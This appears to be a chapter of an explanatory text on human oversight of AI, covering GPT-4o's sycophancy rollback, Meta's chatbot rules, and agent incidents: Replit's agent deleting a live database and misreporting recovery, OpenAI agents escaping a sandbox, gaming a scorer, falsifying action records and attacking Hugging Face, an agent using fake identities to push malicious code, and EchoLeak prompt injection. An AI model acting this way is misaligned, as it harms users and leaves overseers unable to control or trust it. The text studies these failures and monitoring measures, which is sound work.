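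None of OpenAI's release tests for the GPT-4o update measured sycophancy, although staff had discussed that risk in the model for some time and the company had researchers working on related problems such as emotional reliance. Some expert testers said the model's behaviour "felt" slightly off. OpenAI considered withholding the update based on their impressions alone, but launched it because users had responded positively. A week after the release, it said this was the wrong decision.

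The decision to release the update was wrong by OpenAI's own standard, since its published rules for model behavior already discouraged sycophancy. The main problem was missing information, which the A/B tests were badly suited to supply. One change in the update was to train the model partly on users' thumbs-up and thumbs-down ratings, which OpenAI believes helped make it more agreeable. The A/B tests used the same kind of rating as one of their measures. A model that had learned to win approval would do well on a test of approval, so the tests could not independently check the training.

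The software developer Simon Willison (2025) thinks OpenAI's biggest mistake was trusting automated tests and A/B tests over its human testers. The testers had sensed that something was off, but they had not explicitly identified sycophancy, and some were more concerned about a change in tone and style. A short delay to find out what they had noticed would have been reasonable, particularly for an update that OpenAI expected to be fairly subtle, but blocking every launch that made testers uneasy would stop a lot of harmless updates.

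Routine may have contributed to that expectation. By early May 2025, OpenAI had released five major updates to GPT-4o's personality and helpfulness in about a year. This resembles normalisation of deviance, though OpenAI's account does not show that it had launched earlier updates despite similar warnings.

OpenAI handled the model's withdrawal better than its approval. The rollout finished on Friday 25 April, and by Sunday OpenAI could see that the model was not behaving as intended. It changed the model's system prompt late that night as a stopgap. Because the previous version was still available, OpenAI could begin restoring it on Monday, and the process took about 24 hours.

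OpenAI then promised to treat behaviour problems such as deception, unreliability and unsuitable personality as grounds for blocking a launch, even when the evidence was an expert's impression and the A/B tests looked good. It also said it would add tests for sycophancy, let some volunteers try certain updates early, and announce even subtle changes. It admitted that it had not focused enough on how many people now used ChatGPT for deeply personal advice. These details come from OpenAI's own account of its mistake, which may be incomplete.

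### Meta's rules for its chatbots

In August 2025, Reuters reported that an internal Meta document, "GenAI: Content Risk Standards", permitted the company's chatbots to flirt and engage in romantic roleplay with children. Dawn carried the report as *Meta’s AI rules have let bots hold sensual chats with kids*. The document ran to more than 200 pages and defined what staff and contractors should treat as acceptable when building and training chatbots for Facebook, WhatsApp and Instagram. According to the document, Meta's chief ethicist and its legal, public policy and engineering staff had approved the rules.

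Meta confirmed that the document was authentic and said it had removed the passages about flirting and roleplay with children after Reuters asked about them. Spokesperson Andy Stone said such content was "inconsistent with our policies" and should never have been allowed, according to The Decoder. Meta later updated its chatbots to block conversations with teenagers about romance and self-harm.

OpenAI had no release test for the behaviour that went wrong. Meta had written rules, but they permitted harmful behaviour, so a chatbot that flirted with a child could have passed a test based on them. Fixing criteria in advance therefore protects people only if the criteria are sound. Meta's were not, although people from at least three departments had approved them. Most parents would presumably reject them, and if Stone was right, they also contradicted company policy.

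It isn't clear from the approvals why the signers accepted these passages. The document was long enough that some of them may never have read the passages. But *Meta backtracks on rules letting chatbots be creepy to kids* notes that the rules did bar chatbots from describing children under 13 as sexually desirable, so someone had evidently thought about where to draw the line. That makes inattention alone a less convincing explanation for the drafters than for the signers. The published reports also don't establish whether anyone objected and was overruled.

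Commercial pressure may have played a part. Reuters reported that Meta's chief executive, Mark Zuckerberg, had told staff to make the chatbots as engaging as possible after more cautious designs seemed boring. Meta has not commented on whether he influenced the rules. Because each permissive example makes the product a little less boring, an instruction like this can change what a reviewer considers excessive, even if nobody proposes putting children at risk. A written record of objections would help show whether that happened here. Without one, the clearest failing is that the company corrected the rules only when a journalist asked about them.

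### OpenAI's decision to shelve GPT-6.1 Astra

On 28 September 2026, OpenAI confirmed that it would not release GPT-6.1 Astra, a model it had planned to launch in October. Zeff (2026) reported in *OpenAI Scraps Release of New AI Model Over Safety Concerns* (The Wall Street Journal) that the model was better than its predecessors at writing and at completing difficult tasks without human help. Researchers had raised concerns during internal testing. Saachi Jain, OpenAI's head of safety systems, said that the model was worse than its predecessor in two respects: it was not always honest with users about what it had and hadn't done, and it pushed ahead with tasks without asking permission, sometimes using outside tools even when this might be unsafe.

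In spring 2025, OpenAI used its tests for deception mostly to track progress, and they did not directly block launches. After the GPT-4o episode, it promised that deception could stop a release, and 17 months later deception was one of the two reasons it gave for stopping one. The company seems to have kept its promise in this case, even though that meant giving up a more capable product days or weeks before its launch. Zeff calls it a rare case of a major developer abandoning a release over safety.

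Other circumstances made the decision easier. In August 2026, OpenAI announced that it was slowing development after its AI agents attacked other organisations, including the AI platform Hugging Face. The announcement came just over a week after Senator Bernie Sanders threatened Senate action against companies that did not slow down, according to TechSpot. By September, releasing a model that exceeded its instructions would have carried obvious political risks. The decision is therefore weaker evidence of how the company would act without outside scrutiny and with a rival about to launch.

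OpenAI shelved its newest model because, Jain said, it "didn't quite meet the bar" (Ray, 2026, *OpenAI Shelves Newest AI Model After It 'Didn't Quite Meet the Bar'*). Outsiders would learn more from a published account of what the bar was, when OpenAI set it, and who could have overruled Jain's team. Shelving a model keeps it from customers, but the developer can still run it internally. Jain said that OpenAI wanted its development to be safe inside the company too.

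### Whether reviewers correct an unfair system

An organisation may be tempted to release a system it knows to be somewhat unfair, expecting human reviewers to correct the unfair results. Gaudeul, Arrigoni and colleagues tested this idea for the European Commission's Joint Research Centre in *Understanding the Impact of Human Oversight on Discriminatory Outcomes in AI-Supported Decision-Making*.

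The researchers first collected data on 528 people in Italy and Germany. Each person spent five minutes adding up sets of four numbers, and also received a loan in a game and chose how much to pay back. The researchers used the results to measure how good an employee or borrower each person would have been, then trained AI systems to predict this. The "generic" systems used gender, nationality, age, education, income and an interview score, and they favoured men strongly and Germans to a lesser extent. The "fair" systems left out gender and nationality.

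Next, 1,411 professionals in human resources and banking each looked at 12 pairs of these applicants and chose whom to hire or lend to. Some had advice from a fair AI system, some had advice from a generic one, and some had no AI. The researchers told participants which system they had, and warned those with the generic one that relying on it might lead them to discriminate. Participants' pay depended on how well one of their chosen applicants had done.

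The professionals followed the fair systems no more often than the generic ones. In a survey afterwards, they also rated the two kinds as equally fair, despite the warning. Even when a system clearly preferred one applicant, they chose that applicant only about 55 per cent of the time, when ignoring the system would have given about 50. Too much deference was therefore not their main problem. But the advice still affected whom they chose:

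| Advice | Choice between men and women | Choice between Germans and Italians |
|---|---|---|
| None | Professionals favoured women | Germans favoured Germans; Italians favoured neither |
| Fair AI | No clear preference | Germans still favoured Germans |
| Generic AI | Male professionals favoured men | The preference for Germans grew, mostly among Italian professionals |

This breakdown comes from *The Impact of Human-AI Interaction on Discrimination* (Gaudeul, Arrigoni and colleagues, 2025), which is the fuller account. The shorter paper describes the generic system's effect on women as general, but the fuller account finds the reversal among male professionals and a weaker effect among female professionals.

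Reviewers thus let through part of the generic system's bias and brought their own bias to the fair system's advice. They did not make up for this by choosing better applicants. In the lending task, professionals with AI advice got back about 107 to 110 points for every 100 they lent, roughly what they would have got by choosing at random. Following the fair system would have returned 115 and following the generic one 120. These last two figures may be too high because the researchers had no separate group of applicants on which to test the systems.

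Good values might not be enough. On the same figures, the fair system would have earned a lender less than the generic one, so a bank employee who wanted to treat applicants equally would have had to accept a lower return. In follow-up interviews with 13 of the participants, professionals said they would put their company's interests before their own view of fairness. They saw themselves as representing their employer and showed no willingness to challenge its guidelines. Such a reviewer sees the problem but defers before anyone overrules them. Thirteen volunteers are too few to show how common this is, but an employer that expects reviewers to resist an unfair system should at least tell them so.

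Reviewers may also correct some errors more readily than others. Goulas, Megalokonomou and Sotirakopoulos (2026), in *Why do experts miss AI's errors?*, showed 1,339 Greek schoolteachers student work with a deliberately wrong grade of 5 out of 10. Some teachers saw work that deserved an 8, so the grade was too harsh, and others saw work that deserved a 2, so it was too lenient. A label attributed the grade to either a colleague or an AI system. A checklist marked each of the five answers as right or wrong, which made the fair grade easy to work out. The teachers then gave their own grade.

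A teacher who left the 5 unchanged would have been three points off in either case. When the grade was too harsh, teachers who thought it came from a colleague ended up 1.4 points from the fair grade on average, compared with 1.6 points for those who thought it came from an AI system. After adjusting for differences between the teachers, the researchers estimated the gap at 0.3 points, or 22 per cent. When the grade was too lenient, teachers were 1.8 to 1.9 points off, and the label made no statistically significant difference.

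Younger, more highly educated and more technologically confident teachers seemed especially likely to let the harsh AI grade stand, though the differences between groups are uncertain. Goulas and colleagues attribute much of the effect to teachers seeing a harsh AI grader as competent. This explanation is less certain than the main result, because the teachers gave their opinions of the grader only after grading, and the paper also reports that they rated human graders as more able than AI, whether the grader was harsh or lenient.

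The effect was modest, at an extra 0.3 points on a ten-point scale, and the teachers judged a single exercise with no consequences for a real student. It is still worrying for a bank, because a wrongful refusal is also an error on the harsh side. If loan reviewers behave like these teachers, they will be slower to correct a wrongful refusal when it comes from software, and the applicants who most need a reviewer's help will be less likely to get it.

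Neither experiment gave people the advantage reviewers most often claim, which is knowledge of someone's circumstances. The professionals saw the same facts about applicants that the AI systems had used, and the teachers saw only an exercise and a checklist. Several teachers commented that they would normally allow for illness, learning difficulties or trouble at home, and the professionals thought they could judge individual cases better than software could. They may be right, but such discretion can lead to favouritism as well as compassion. A deployer would have to compare reviewers' decisions across groups to find out which was happening.

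Gaudeul and colleagues recommend monitoring final outcomes, giving reviewers guidance on when to override, and letting them record their reasons. The bank can check final outcomes before release by having its reviewers work through the old applications with the new software. Suppose they reverse half of the wrongful refusals among ordinary applicants but only a third among recent job changers, whose pay records are harder to read. The rate of wrongful refusals falls from 4 to 2 per cent for the first group and from 12 to 8 per cent for the second. Both groups are better off, but creditworthy job changers are now four times as likely as other creditworthy applicants to be refused, up from three times with the software alone. The system also still fails the 5 per cent limit that the bank set in April, so whoever holds the veto should block the release.

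## Supervising AI agents while they work

Suppose the bank repairs and releases its scoring system, then replaces it a year later with an AI agent. For each application, the agent fetches the credit record, contacts the employer, updates the applicant's file, makes a decision and sends the letter. A wrong recommendation from the old system had no effect until a reviewer confirmed it, but the agent's mistakes take effect unless somebody stops them.

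### Why agents are harder to supervise

Errors can accumulate over a long task. If the agent takes 20 steps per application and gets each one right 99 per cent of the time, independently of the others, it completes only about 82 per cent of applications without a mistake. One mistake can also cause others. An agent that misreads a job change at the third step may record too low an income at the fourth, and the mortgage department may later rely on that figure.

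Passi and Singh point out that people who give an agent a goal also let the agent decide how to reach it. They cite the AI Scientist, a system for automating research that Sakana AI introduced in 2024. When its experiments ran past the time limit, the system tried to edit the code to extend the limit, though it should have made the experiments faster.

The faster a system acts, the more harm it can do before anyone notices a fault. In August 2012, a faulty software release at the trading firm Knight Capital sent more than four million orders into the market within 45 minutes. The firm lost more than $460 million, about $10 million a minute. *Lessons from External Review of DeepMind's Scheming Inability Safety Case* (2026) uses the case, which did not involve an AI agent, to show that a single accepted change can do severe harm under ordinary human oversight.

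Reading the record afterwards is slow too. Passi and Singh describe a test of Magentic-One, a team of five cooperating agents. Researchers asked it to name the westernmost and easternmost US cities where presidents were born. To answer, the agents exchanged 90 messages totalling 7,230 words, which would take a person about half an hour to read.

### Permissions and approvals

The supervisor first decides what the agent may do. The bank could let it read credit records but not change them, and draft letters but not send them. Passi and Singh call such limits configuration, and distinguish them from guidance, which tells the agent how to work within the limits. Unlike guidance, a limit enforced by the surrounding software can hold even when the agent disregards its instructions.

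Guidance also takes effort to write. In the computational biology laboratory that Passi and Singh studied, the team debated how much to tell an agent before a test. A minimal prompt gave it the goal, the data and the desired output, while a maximal prompt added intermediate steps, file conventions and ready-made functions. The project supervisor worried that a maximal prompt could "smuggle a solution" into the test, leaving the agent to assemble an answer the scientists had already worked out. In one small experiment, the agent did slightly worse with the minimal prompt, but the maximal one cost more to run. The bank could likewise write down how to treat every kind of job change, but it would first have to know which kinds cause trouble.

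The bank can also make the agent ask permission before it acts. When OpenAI announced an agent mode for ChatGPT in 2025, it told users "you're always in control", because the agent would request permission before consequential actions. Requiring approval for every action is impractical. At 120 applications an hour and 20 steps each, the bank's agent takes 2,400 actions an hour, and approving each one in ten seconds would take almost seven hours of staff time. The bank could instead require approval only for letters and changes to the applicant's file, which are sensible choices because they are hard to undo or affect people outside the bank. That would mean 240 requests an hour, or 40 minutes of work.

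Ten seconds is still too short to judge a refusal. An approver who sees "send refusal letter" without the pay records is in the same position as the reviewer who confirmed a refusal in nine seconds. Passi and Singh say users struggle to assess an agent's intermediate results because they can't easily reconstruct how the agent reached them. Their fieldwork did not measure how many harmful actions approval prompts stop. The bank could measure this for its own staff by planting harmful requests among the real ones and blocking any that an approver lets through.

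### Monitoring, stopping and reversing

Someone watching the bank's agent through a scrolling log would see 40 new lines a minute. Passi and Singh recommend picking out the few signs that would reveal a serious problem in time to act. In one laboratory task, agents had to label when a fruit fly's leg was on the ground and when it was in the air. The lead researcher, Ryo, checked a plot of the left and right front legs over two seconds. A walking fly alternates its legs, so one line should rise as the other falls. If the lines move together, the analysis has already gone wrong.

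The plot is quick to read, but it may not show a subtler error. Python numbers items from zero and MATLAB from one, so an agent that moves data between the two programming languages can shift every label by one video frame. The code runs without errors and the plot still looks plausible. For the bank, a comparable sign would be the hourly refusal rate among recent job changers.

Once a fault is noticeable, the harm depends on how fast the agent works and how long people take to notice the fault, decide what to do and stop the agent. If the bank's supervisor takes 15 minutes to notice a fault, ten to decide and five to reach someone who can halt the agent, the agent will process another 60 applications at its rate of two a minute.

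Stopping the agent doesn't recall letters it has already sent. The bank could hold each refusal letter for an hour before sending it, which would let it withdraw all 60. It could also keep copies of applicants' files where the agent cannot alter them, and practise restoring the files from those copies.

### The deletion of a live database by Replit's agent

In July 2025, Jason Lemkin, who runs SaaStr, a community for founders of software companies, was building an app with a coding agent from Replit, which writes and runs software from plain-language instructions. Lemkin had declared a code freeze, meaning that nothing should change, and had told the agent to "always show all proposed changes before implementing" (SFist, 2025). According to SaaStr, he had warned the agent eleven times in capital letters.

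The agent kept changing code. After some database queries came back empty, it ran destructive commands on the live database, which held real business data. Lemkin said the agent had deleted the entire database. The agent then wrote that rolling back to an earlier version would not restore the data. This was wrong, and Lemkin recovered the data himself, according to Fortune (2025).

In screenshots that Lemkin published, the agent's messages said that it had "panicked" and called its actions a "catastrophic failure of judgment". The messages are weak evidence of why it deleted the data. Passi and Singh warn that explanations a model produces after the fact can be inaccurate in ways that are hard to detect, and this agent had just given false information about the rollback. What people had left possible is easier to establish:

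| What the agent did | What people had left possible | What Replit changed |
|---|---|---|
| Changed code during a freeze | The agent could still edit code, so the freeze depended on its following instructions | Added a mode in which the agent can only plan |
| Deleted live data | Development work and the live app shared one database, and the agent had direct access to it | Separated the two databases automatically |
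| Gave false information about recovery | Lemkin initially relied on the agent to learn whether he could recover the data | Improved the rollback system |

The agent's disregard of clear instructions was an algorithm failure, but the shared database was a human failure for which Replit is more responsible than its customer. SaaStr asks whether it was partly at fault and explains that it never imagined the preview and development versions would share a database. Someone who buys a tool for building software without a developer is unlikely to ask about that. Replit's chief executive, Amjad Masad, offered a refund and said the deletion "should never be possible". The Stack quotes a description of the rollback tool that explicitly includes database changes, so the information about recovery also existed outside the conversation with the agent.

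According to Replit's documentation, a published app now uses one database and the editor another, so development work doesn't directly change live data. This separation is a better safeguard than another warning because it works even if the agent disobeys. It wouldn't help the bank much, because the bank's agent has to work on live files. The bank would need to narrow the agent's permissions and keep copies the agent can't reach. Public accounts of the Replit case come mainly from Lemkin's posts and Replit's replies, so the exact order of events is uncertain.

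### The warnings before the attack on Hugging Face

Lemkin was a customer with limited knowledge of the product. A developer testing its own agents has security staff, alarms and access to the full records, but it can still miss a problem. In July 2026, while OpenAI was evaluating its agents' hacking ability, the agents escaped an isolated test environment and broke into the systems of Hugging Face, a platform for sharing AI models.

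METR, which evaluates AI models, investigated the agents' behaviour with a researcher from Redwood Research, an AI safety group. METR's *Brief independent investigation of agents' behavior, reasoning and collaboration* (2026) found that about 1,200 agents communicated on an unauthorised message board, although OpenAI had meant to isolate them from one another. They posted more than 70,000 messages and files in under a week, and about 700 joined the attack. They seem to have been looking mainly for clues to how the test's automatic scorer worked.

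OpenAI had deliberately reduced the safeguards for these tests, because it wanted to measure everything the models could do. It already used automated monitors to read the reasoning that its models write while working, known as the chain of thought. According to OpenAI's *The Hugging Face incident and the road ahead* (2026), those monitors covered many training runs and most of its staff's use of coding agents, but not these tests. That left general security alarms and the people who answered them. OpenAI gives the sequence in a separate technical report:

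| Date in 2026 | What OpenAI noticed | What it did |
|---|---|---|
| Late May | An internal team saw an agent using a message board, and agents reaching the internet without permission | The leaders of the July response remained unaware of the board |
| 27 June | A security alarm led responders to a hacking test and the message board | On-call staff advised that they did not need to stop the test |
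| 4–7 July | A shared software service failed, and responders found that someone had gained administrator access | Rebuilt the service, revoked the agents' credentials and resumed testing |
| 8–13 July | No alarm that OpenAI has reported | Testing continued while the agents attacked Hugging Face |
| 16–17 July | Hugging Face announced a break-in | Asked Hugging Face, as a customer, whether its own data was affected |
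| 19 July | An alarm flagged unusual activity on OpenAI's own systems | Began stopping the tests five and a half hours later |
| 20–21 July | Credentials in the agents' files matched some that Hugging Face had already replaced | Told Hugging Face, blocked the test and informed the public |

Two groups at OpenAI had come across the message board before July, but the leaders of the July response didn't know that it existed or why it mattered. They rebuilt the software service, which happened to erase the board, and the agents created another within days. As at Cruise, some people in the company had the information, but it had not reached those who could have used it.

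The decision on 27 June was a different kind of failure. The responders had traced the alarm to the right test and found the board, but they decided the test could continue. OpenAI doesn't explain why, but the alarm probably seemed less serious because a test of hacking ability is supposed to produce activity that looks like hacking.

On 19 July, the alarm sounded at 12:03 UTC, but OpenAI's responders did not begin stopping the tests until 17:37. The agents read 956 stored passwords, keys and other secrets at 14:43, and one of them created an administrator account at 16:48. Much of that day's damage to OpenAI's own systems therefore came after the alarm. The alarm was unrelated to Hugging Face, which had discovered the break-in itself. If the agents had left OpenAI's systems alone, OpenAI might have taken longer to discover its part in the attack.

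People had also given the agents tasks that may have been impossible. The test had 898 tasks, including 198 that no OpenAI model had ever solved, and 93 per cent of the tasks that agents discussed on the board were among those 198. OpenAI found that agents with harder tasks and more room to reason were more likely to join in. It now plans to reward models for reporting a broken task or stopping safely.

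This account of what people noticed comes from OpenAI alone. METR's investigation did not cover the company's safeguards or response. OpenAI also set the dates under review and could redact non-public information. The company accepts some blame. Its technical report says early signals "could have triggered an earlier response", and its public summary, published the same day, says they "should have".

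### Changes to OpenAI's supervision

OpenAI now requires automated monitoring of the chain of thought whenever a model at least as capable as GPT-5.6 Sol uses tools in training or testing. Severe alerts page researchers and security engineers around the clock. If they cannot confirm within 30 minutes that an alert is a false alarm, OpenAI expects them to pause the activity.

The 30-minute rule puts the burden of proof on whoever wants to continue. If it had applied on 19 July and the alarm had paged someone at once, the tests would have stopped by about 12:33, two hours before the agents read the secrets. The rule might not have changed the decision on 27 June, because a responder who considers suspicious activity normal for a hacking test can still dismiss the alert. OpenAI is therefore also defining which behaviours staff must escalate, including unauthorised coordination between agents,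 and who can stop a run or approve its restart. It is building tools to halt tests across the company and working on a way to end them automatically when nobody answers a page.

OpenAI says its current monitors would have alerted the security team more than a day before the agents breached Hugging Face. This is plausible but may be optimistic, because the company refined its monitoring with hindsight from this incident. An earlier alert would have helped only if someone had acted on it.

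In August 2026, OpenAI was still extending its monitors to cover all work in which a model has access to tools. For models in the same class as Astra, which the company thinks may have critical hacking abilities, monitoring was already required for all use with tools, including use outside training and testing.

Anthropic and Meta have also disclosed that their models hacked real systems during testing, according to Axios' *OpenAI saw warning signs weeks before Hugging Face breach* (2026), and The Decoder reports that METR has documented dozens more incidents across the major AI companies. Outsiders may struggle to judge how well a developer supervises its own agents. Google DeepMind published a detailed argument that its Gemini 2.5 Pro model could not cause severe harm by covertly pursuing its own aims, including when used inside the company. According to *Lessons from External Review of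 DeepMind's Scheming Inability Safety Case*, reviewers could not tell from that argument which teams would use the model or what oversight would apply to them.

### Monitoring a model's reasoning

Reading a model's reasoning as it works can be more informative than asking it for an explanation later. In the Hugging Face incident, agents wrote openly about deceiving the automatic scorer. METR found that they were keen to tamper with the record of their actions but not with their reasoning, apparently because they did not expect the scorer to read it. Agents had falsified actions in about 7 per cent of the transcripts, though METR found only small, obvious tests. A monitor that read only the actions could therefore have missed things that the reasoning revealed.

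People can accidentally spoil the evidence in a model's written reasoning. If a developer penalises a model for taking shortcuts and mistakenly applies the penalty to its reasoning too, the model can avoid the penalty by not mentioning its shortcuts. A model that took 40 shortcuts in 100 tasks and discussed 30 of them before the mistake might still take 40 afterwards but discuss only 10.

A supervisor who relied on the model's reasoning would think shortcuts had fallen by two-thirds, although the model took as many as before. METR notes that OpenAI tries to avoid training on its models' chains of thought. Developers also need to check the reasoning against a separate measure of what the model did, since the reasoning alone would not reveal that it leaves out shortcuts.

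### Automated monitors and human reviewers

The main argument for automated monitors is that people cannot read enough. METR's investigators had about 1,300 transcripts, many of them millions of tokens long (a token is a short piece of text, often part of a word). They spent six days at OpenAI, used about $400,000 worth of computing credits, and relied mostly on AI agents to read the transcripts. They say that an investigation on this scale would have been completely infeasible in that time without AI.

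Their experience also shows the weaknesses of automated reading. One agent left a large amount of data out of a draft chart, and the investigators did not notice for some time. The model they used, GPT-5.6 Sol, often adopted the viewpoint of the agents it was reading about, and gave a misleadingly mild description of a plainly malicious act. Some of the attacking agents ran on the same model, and METR could not rule out that it had deliberately misled the investigators. METR thinks a reasonable human researcher with enough time would have avoided most of these errors.

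Monitors also create work for people. Suppose a company's agents take a million actions a day, ten of them harmful. A monitor that catches nine of those, and wrongly flags one in a thousand harmless actions, raises about 1,000 false alarms a day. Reviewing the alerts at ten minutes each would occupy 21 people full-time, and fewer than one alert in a hundred would be real. Staff would soon expect every alert to be false. Letting the monitor pause agents automatically would avoid the wait for a person, but 1,000 unnecessary pauses a day would make the agents almost useless. Automatic stops therefore suit a few clear violations, such as an attempt to enter a forbidden system, and tasks that a company can interrupt with little disruption.

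The best example here of a person stopping an agent from doing harm comes from a July 2026 test of hacking ability at the UK AI Security Institute (AISI), a government body that tests advanced models. An agent running on Anthropic's Mythos 5 proposed a harmful change to an open-source software project, then used fake identities to press for approval from one of the maintainers, who decide which changes to accept. The maintainer, who was not part of the test, recognised the code as malicious and refused.

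During an AISI test, agents began taking unauthorised actions on 25 July, but nobody had built a monitor to watch the test as it ran. On 28 July, a general security alarm flagged unusual data leaving the test systems. Staff began reviewing the agent's activity within minutes and ended every run within an hour. AISI's *Incident Report* counts 19 unauthorised actions, 17 of them by Mythos 5, in 10 of 122 runs. It found no resulting harm in the outside world, but says that several cases came close and that avoiding harm in them depended on human vigilance.

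The maintainer had an advantage over OpenAI's on-call staff, because the harmful change could not take effect without the maintainer's approval. At OpenAI, the test continued unless someone intervened, so a responder who was unsure or distracted left it running. The maintainer also knew the project and had time to examine the code. One refusal is too little evidence to estimate how often maintainers catch such attempts. AISI has decided to add monitors that can flag or block an agent's actions as they happen.

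The bank could give its reviewers the same advantage by treating each refusal letter as a proposal that expires unless a person approves it. If 30 of the 120 applications an hour end in refusal, two reviewers could spend four minutes on each of those files. Software could monitor the agent's other actions and stop it if it tried to reach a system outside its permissions. The bank would save less on staff than if the agent sent every letter itself, but a reviewer who fell behind would delay a refusal instead of letting a wrong one through.

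## Finding the cause after a failure

Suppose that, despite these precautions, one of the bank's reviewers approves a refusal letter for a creditworthy applicant who has just changed jobs. The applicant complains, and the bank appoints an investigator to explain why the agent proposed the refusal and why nothing stopped it.

### The investigator's procedure

The investigator preserves the records before anyone repairs the fault. These include the agent's log, the version of the model it ran on, its instructions, the pay records as they stood that day, and a copy of what the reviewer saw. Repairs can destroy evidence, as when OpenAI rebuilt a software service and erased its agents' message board.

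The next step is to build a single timeline from every source, with all timestamps converted to the same clock. It should show what each person knew at each moment, because a warning that looks obvious afterwards may have been one of fifty they received that morning.

The investigator then lists every safeguard that could have stopped the refusal, including any that the bank had removed or never installed, and asks whether the harm would still have happened if each one had worked. Suppose the reviewer approved the letter in nine seconds, but the screen showed only payments from the old employer. The reviewer would have made the same decision after four minutes with that screen, so the haste was a fault but did not cause this refusal. A screen showing payments from every employer might have prevented it.

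Finally, the investigator looks for the earlier decisions that led to each failed safeguard. This includes finding out who chose that screen, what they knew, and which alternatives they rejected. Every decision has earlier causes, so this search could go on indefinitely. A practical place to stop is a decision that the bank, its supplier or a regulator could make differently next time.

### Kinds of cause and the records they need

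A checklist helps the investigator avoid settling on the first plausible cause. The aviation industry uses the Human Factors Analysis and Classification System (HFACS), which sorts causes into four levels. The lowest, unsafe acts, roughly matches Reason's active failures, and most of his latent failures belong in the other three. Ezell, Roberts-Gaal and Chan (2025), in *Incident Analysis for AI Agents*, propose a comparable scheme for the agent itself, with three kinds of cause. The bank could apply both:

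| Kind of cause | How it might appear in the loan case | Records that would show it |
|---|---|---|
| HFACS: unsafe act | The reviewer approves the letter without opening the pay records | Log of what the reviewer opened and when |
| HFACS: precondition for an unsafe act | The screen leaves out the new employer | Saved copy of the screen, shift rota |
| HFACS: unsafe supervision | A supervisor assigns more files than anyone can read | Quotas, results of seeded-error tests |
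| HFACS: organisational influence | The bank rewards lending managers for speed | Bonus rules, budgets, minutes of meetings |
| Agent: system factor | A model update changed how the agent reads pay records | Change logs, training documents, the developer's standing instructions |
| Agent: contextual factor | The employer's payroll service was down, so the agent never received the April payslip | The bank's request, tool errors, documents the agent retrieved |
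| Agent: cognitive error | The agent received the April payslip but overlooked it | The agent's inputs, written reasoning and actions |

Ezell and colleagues use "cognitive error" to mean an observable flaw in what an agent does, without assuming that the agent thinks as a person does. The failures in the last two rows look the same from the outside, as a refusal that ignores the April payslip. The records are needed to tell them apart, because one calls for a more reliable connection to the payroll service and the other for a better agent.

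Public information is often not detailed enough to distinguish between possible causes. Ezell and colleagues give the example of EchoLeak, a weakness that researchers found in Microsoft 365 Copilot, an AI assistant for office work. An email with hidden instructions could make the assistant reveal confidential data. Outsiders could not tell whether Copilot had failed to distinguish the hidden commands from its user's requests, or had identified them as malicious and complied anyway. To find out, investigators would need the activity logs and the model's written reasoning, though that reasoning does not always reflect how the model reached its answer.

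The records may also be deleted before anyone asks for them. In 2025, Anthropic kept inputs and outputs for 30 days by default, and both Anthropic and OpenAI let approved customers choose to have nothing stored. An applicant who complained after six weeks could therefore find the evidence gone. Ezell and colleagues suggest longer storage where agents do riskier work, such as helping with financial decisions, but acknowledge that complete logs are costly to keep and full of personal information.

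The scheme covers the agent and its surroundings but has no category for the reviewer. An investigator who used it alone might fully explain the agent's mistake without asking why a person approved the letter. HFACS covers the reviewer but has no category for the agent, so the bank needs both.

### The 2018 Uber crash in Tempe

On the night of 18 March 2018, an Uber self-driving test car hit and killed Elaine Herzberg, 49, as she pushed a bicycle across a road in Tempe, Arizona. Rafaela Vasquez, whom Uber employed to watch the road and take over in an emergency, was in the driver's seat.

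The National Transportation Safety Board (NTSB), an independent US agency, investigated. The NTSB's *Collision Between Vehicle Controlled by Developmental Automated Driving System and Pedestrian* (2019) combines the car's sensor data with video of the driver to reconstruct the last six seconds:

| Seconds before impact | Car | Driver |
|---|---|---|
| 6 | Travelling at about 44 mph | Looks down towards the centre console |
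| 5.6 | Radar detects Herzberg about 350 feet ahead; the software classifies her as a vehicle | Looking down |
| 5.2 to 1.5 | The software switches between "vehicle", "bicycle" and "other" | Looking down |
| 1.2 | The software recognises an emergency and holds back its braking for one second, without an alert | Looks up about a second before impact |
| 0.2 | The software sounds an alert and plans a gradual slowdown | Looking at the road |
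| 0.02 | Travelling at 39 mph | Starts to steer away |

The software never classified Herzberg as a pedestrian, and it was not designed to account for people crossing away from a crosswalk. Each time it changed its classification of her, it discarded her earlier positions, so it could not detect that she was moving into the car's path.

Several safeguards could have broken this sequence, and the evidence about them varies in strength:

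| Safeguard | Why it failed | Would it have prevented the death? | Earlier decision by Uber |
|---|---|---|---|
| Driver watching the road | Vasquez was looking down | Probably; an attentive driver had two to four seconds to respond | To rely on the driver in emergencies |
| Prediction of Herzberg's path | The software discarded her earlier positions | Yes, in Uber's simulation of a later version | To test on city streets despite this limitation |
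| Volvo's automatic emergency braking | It was off while Uber's software drove | Probably; in Volvo's simulations the car missed her in 17 of 20 variations and hit her at under 10 mph in the rest | To switch it off because the two systems' radars could interfere |
| Second employee in the car | Uber had removed that role about five months earlier | Uncertain | To combine two jobs and run more cars |
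| Checks of the driver-facing video | Supervisors rarely watched it | Uncertain | To check mainly after someone reported a violation |

Uber and Volvo both had a stake in the results of their simulations, and Volvo's assumed perfect sensors. Thatcham Research, a British testing organisation, provided some independent support for Volvo's results. It recreated the crash with a dummy and found that a standard car of the same model avoided hitting the dummy or slowed significantly.

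The one-second delay in braking probably mattered less than it might seem. The car was travelling at 43 mph when the software recognised the emergency, and the software let braking increase by only 5 metres per second squared each second. If the car had started braking immediately, it would have lost about 8 mph in the remaining 1.2 seconds and hit Herzberg at about 35 mph instead of 39. Removing the delay would have helped much more if Uber had also relaxed the limit on how quickly braking could increase, as it did after the crash.

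### Three verdicts from the same facts

The case against Vasquez is strong. She was looking down for 34 per cent of the time the car was moving, once for 26.5 seconds on the same stretch of road. According to a streaming service's records, her account was playing a television show throughout the trip. Uber banned phone use at the wheel, and she had completed the route 73 times. She told investigators that she had been using the car's tablet, but its data showed no such activity. Darkness does not explain the crash, because when police repeated the scene under the same lighting, an officer driving slowly could see a stand-in for Herzberg from 637 feet away.

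Someone could equally blame the software, which tracked Herzberg for more than five seconds without correctly predicting her path. The sensors had detected her, so the failure was in the algorithm. But the system was still under development, and Uber had put a driver in the car because it expected the system to make mistakes.

That expectation strengthens the case against the company. Uber's software could not anticipate that people would cross the road away from crosswalks, and its training course used motorised dummies to teach drivers to watch for them. In effect, Uber relied on drivers to cover for a known weakness, then made their job harder by removing the second employee. Uber also knew that some drivers broke the phone rule. It checked videos infrequently but still caught 18 drivers between April 2017 and February 2018. The NTSB found no evidence that anyone had reviewed Vasquez's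 recordings. The obstacle to using Volvo's braking system was also solvable. By December 2018, Uber had changed its radar frequency and had both systems working together.

### What the Board and the courts concluded

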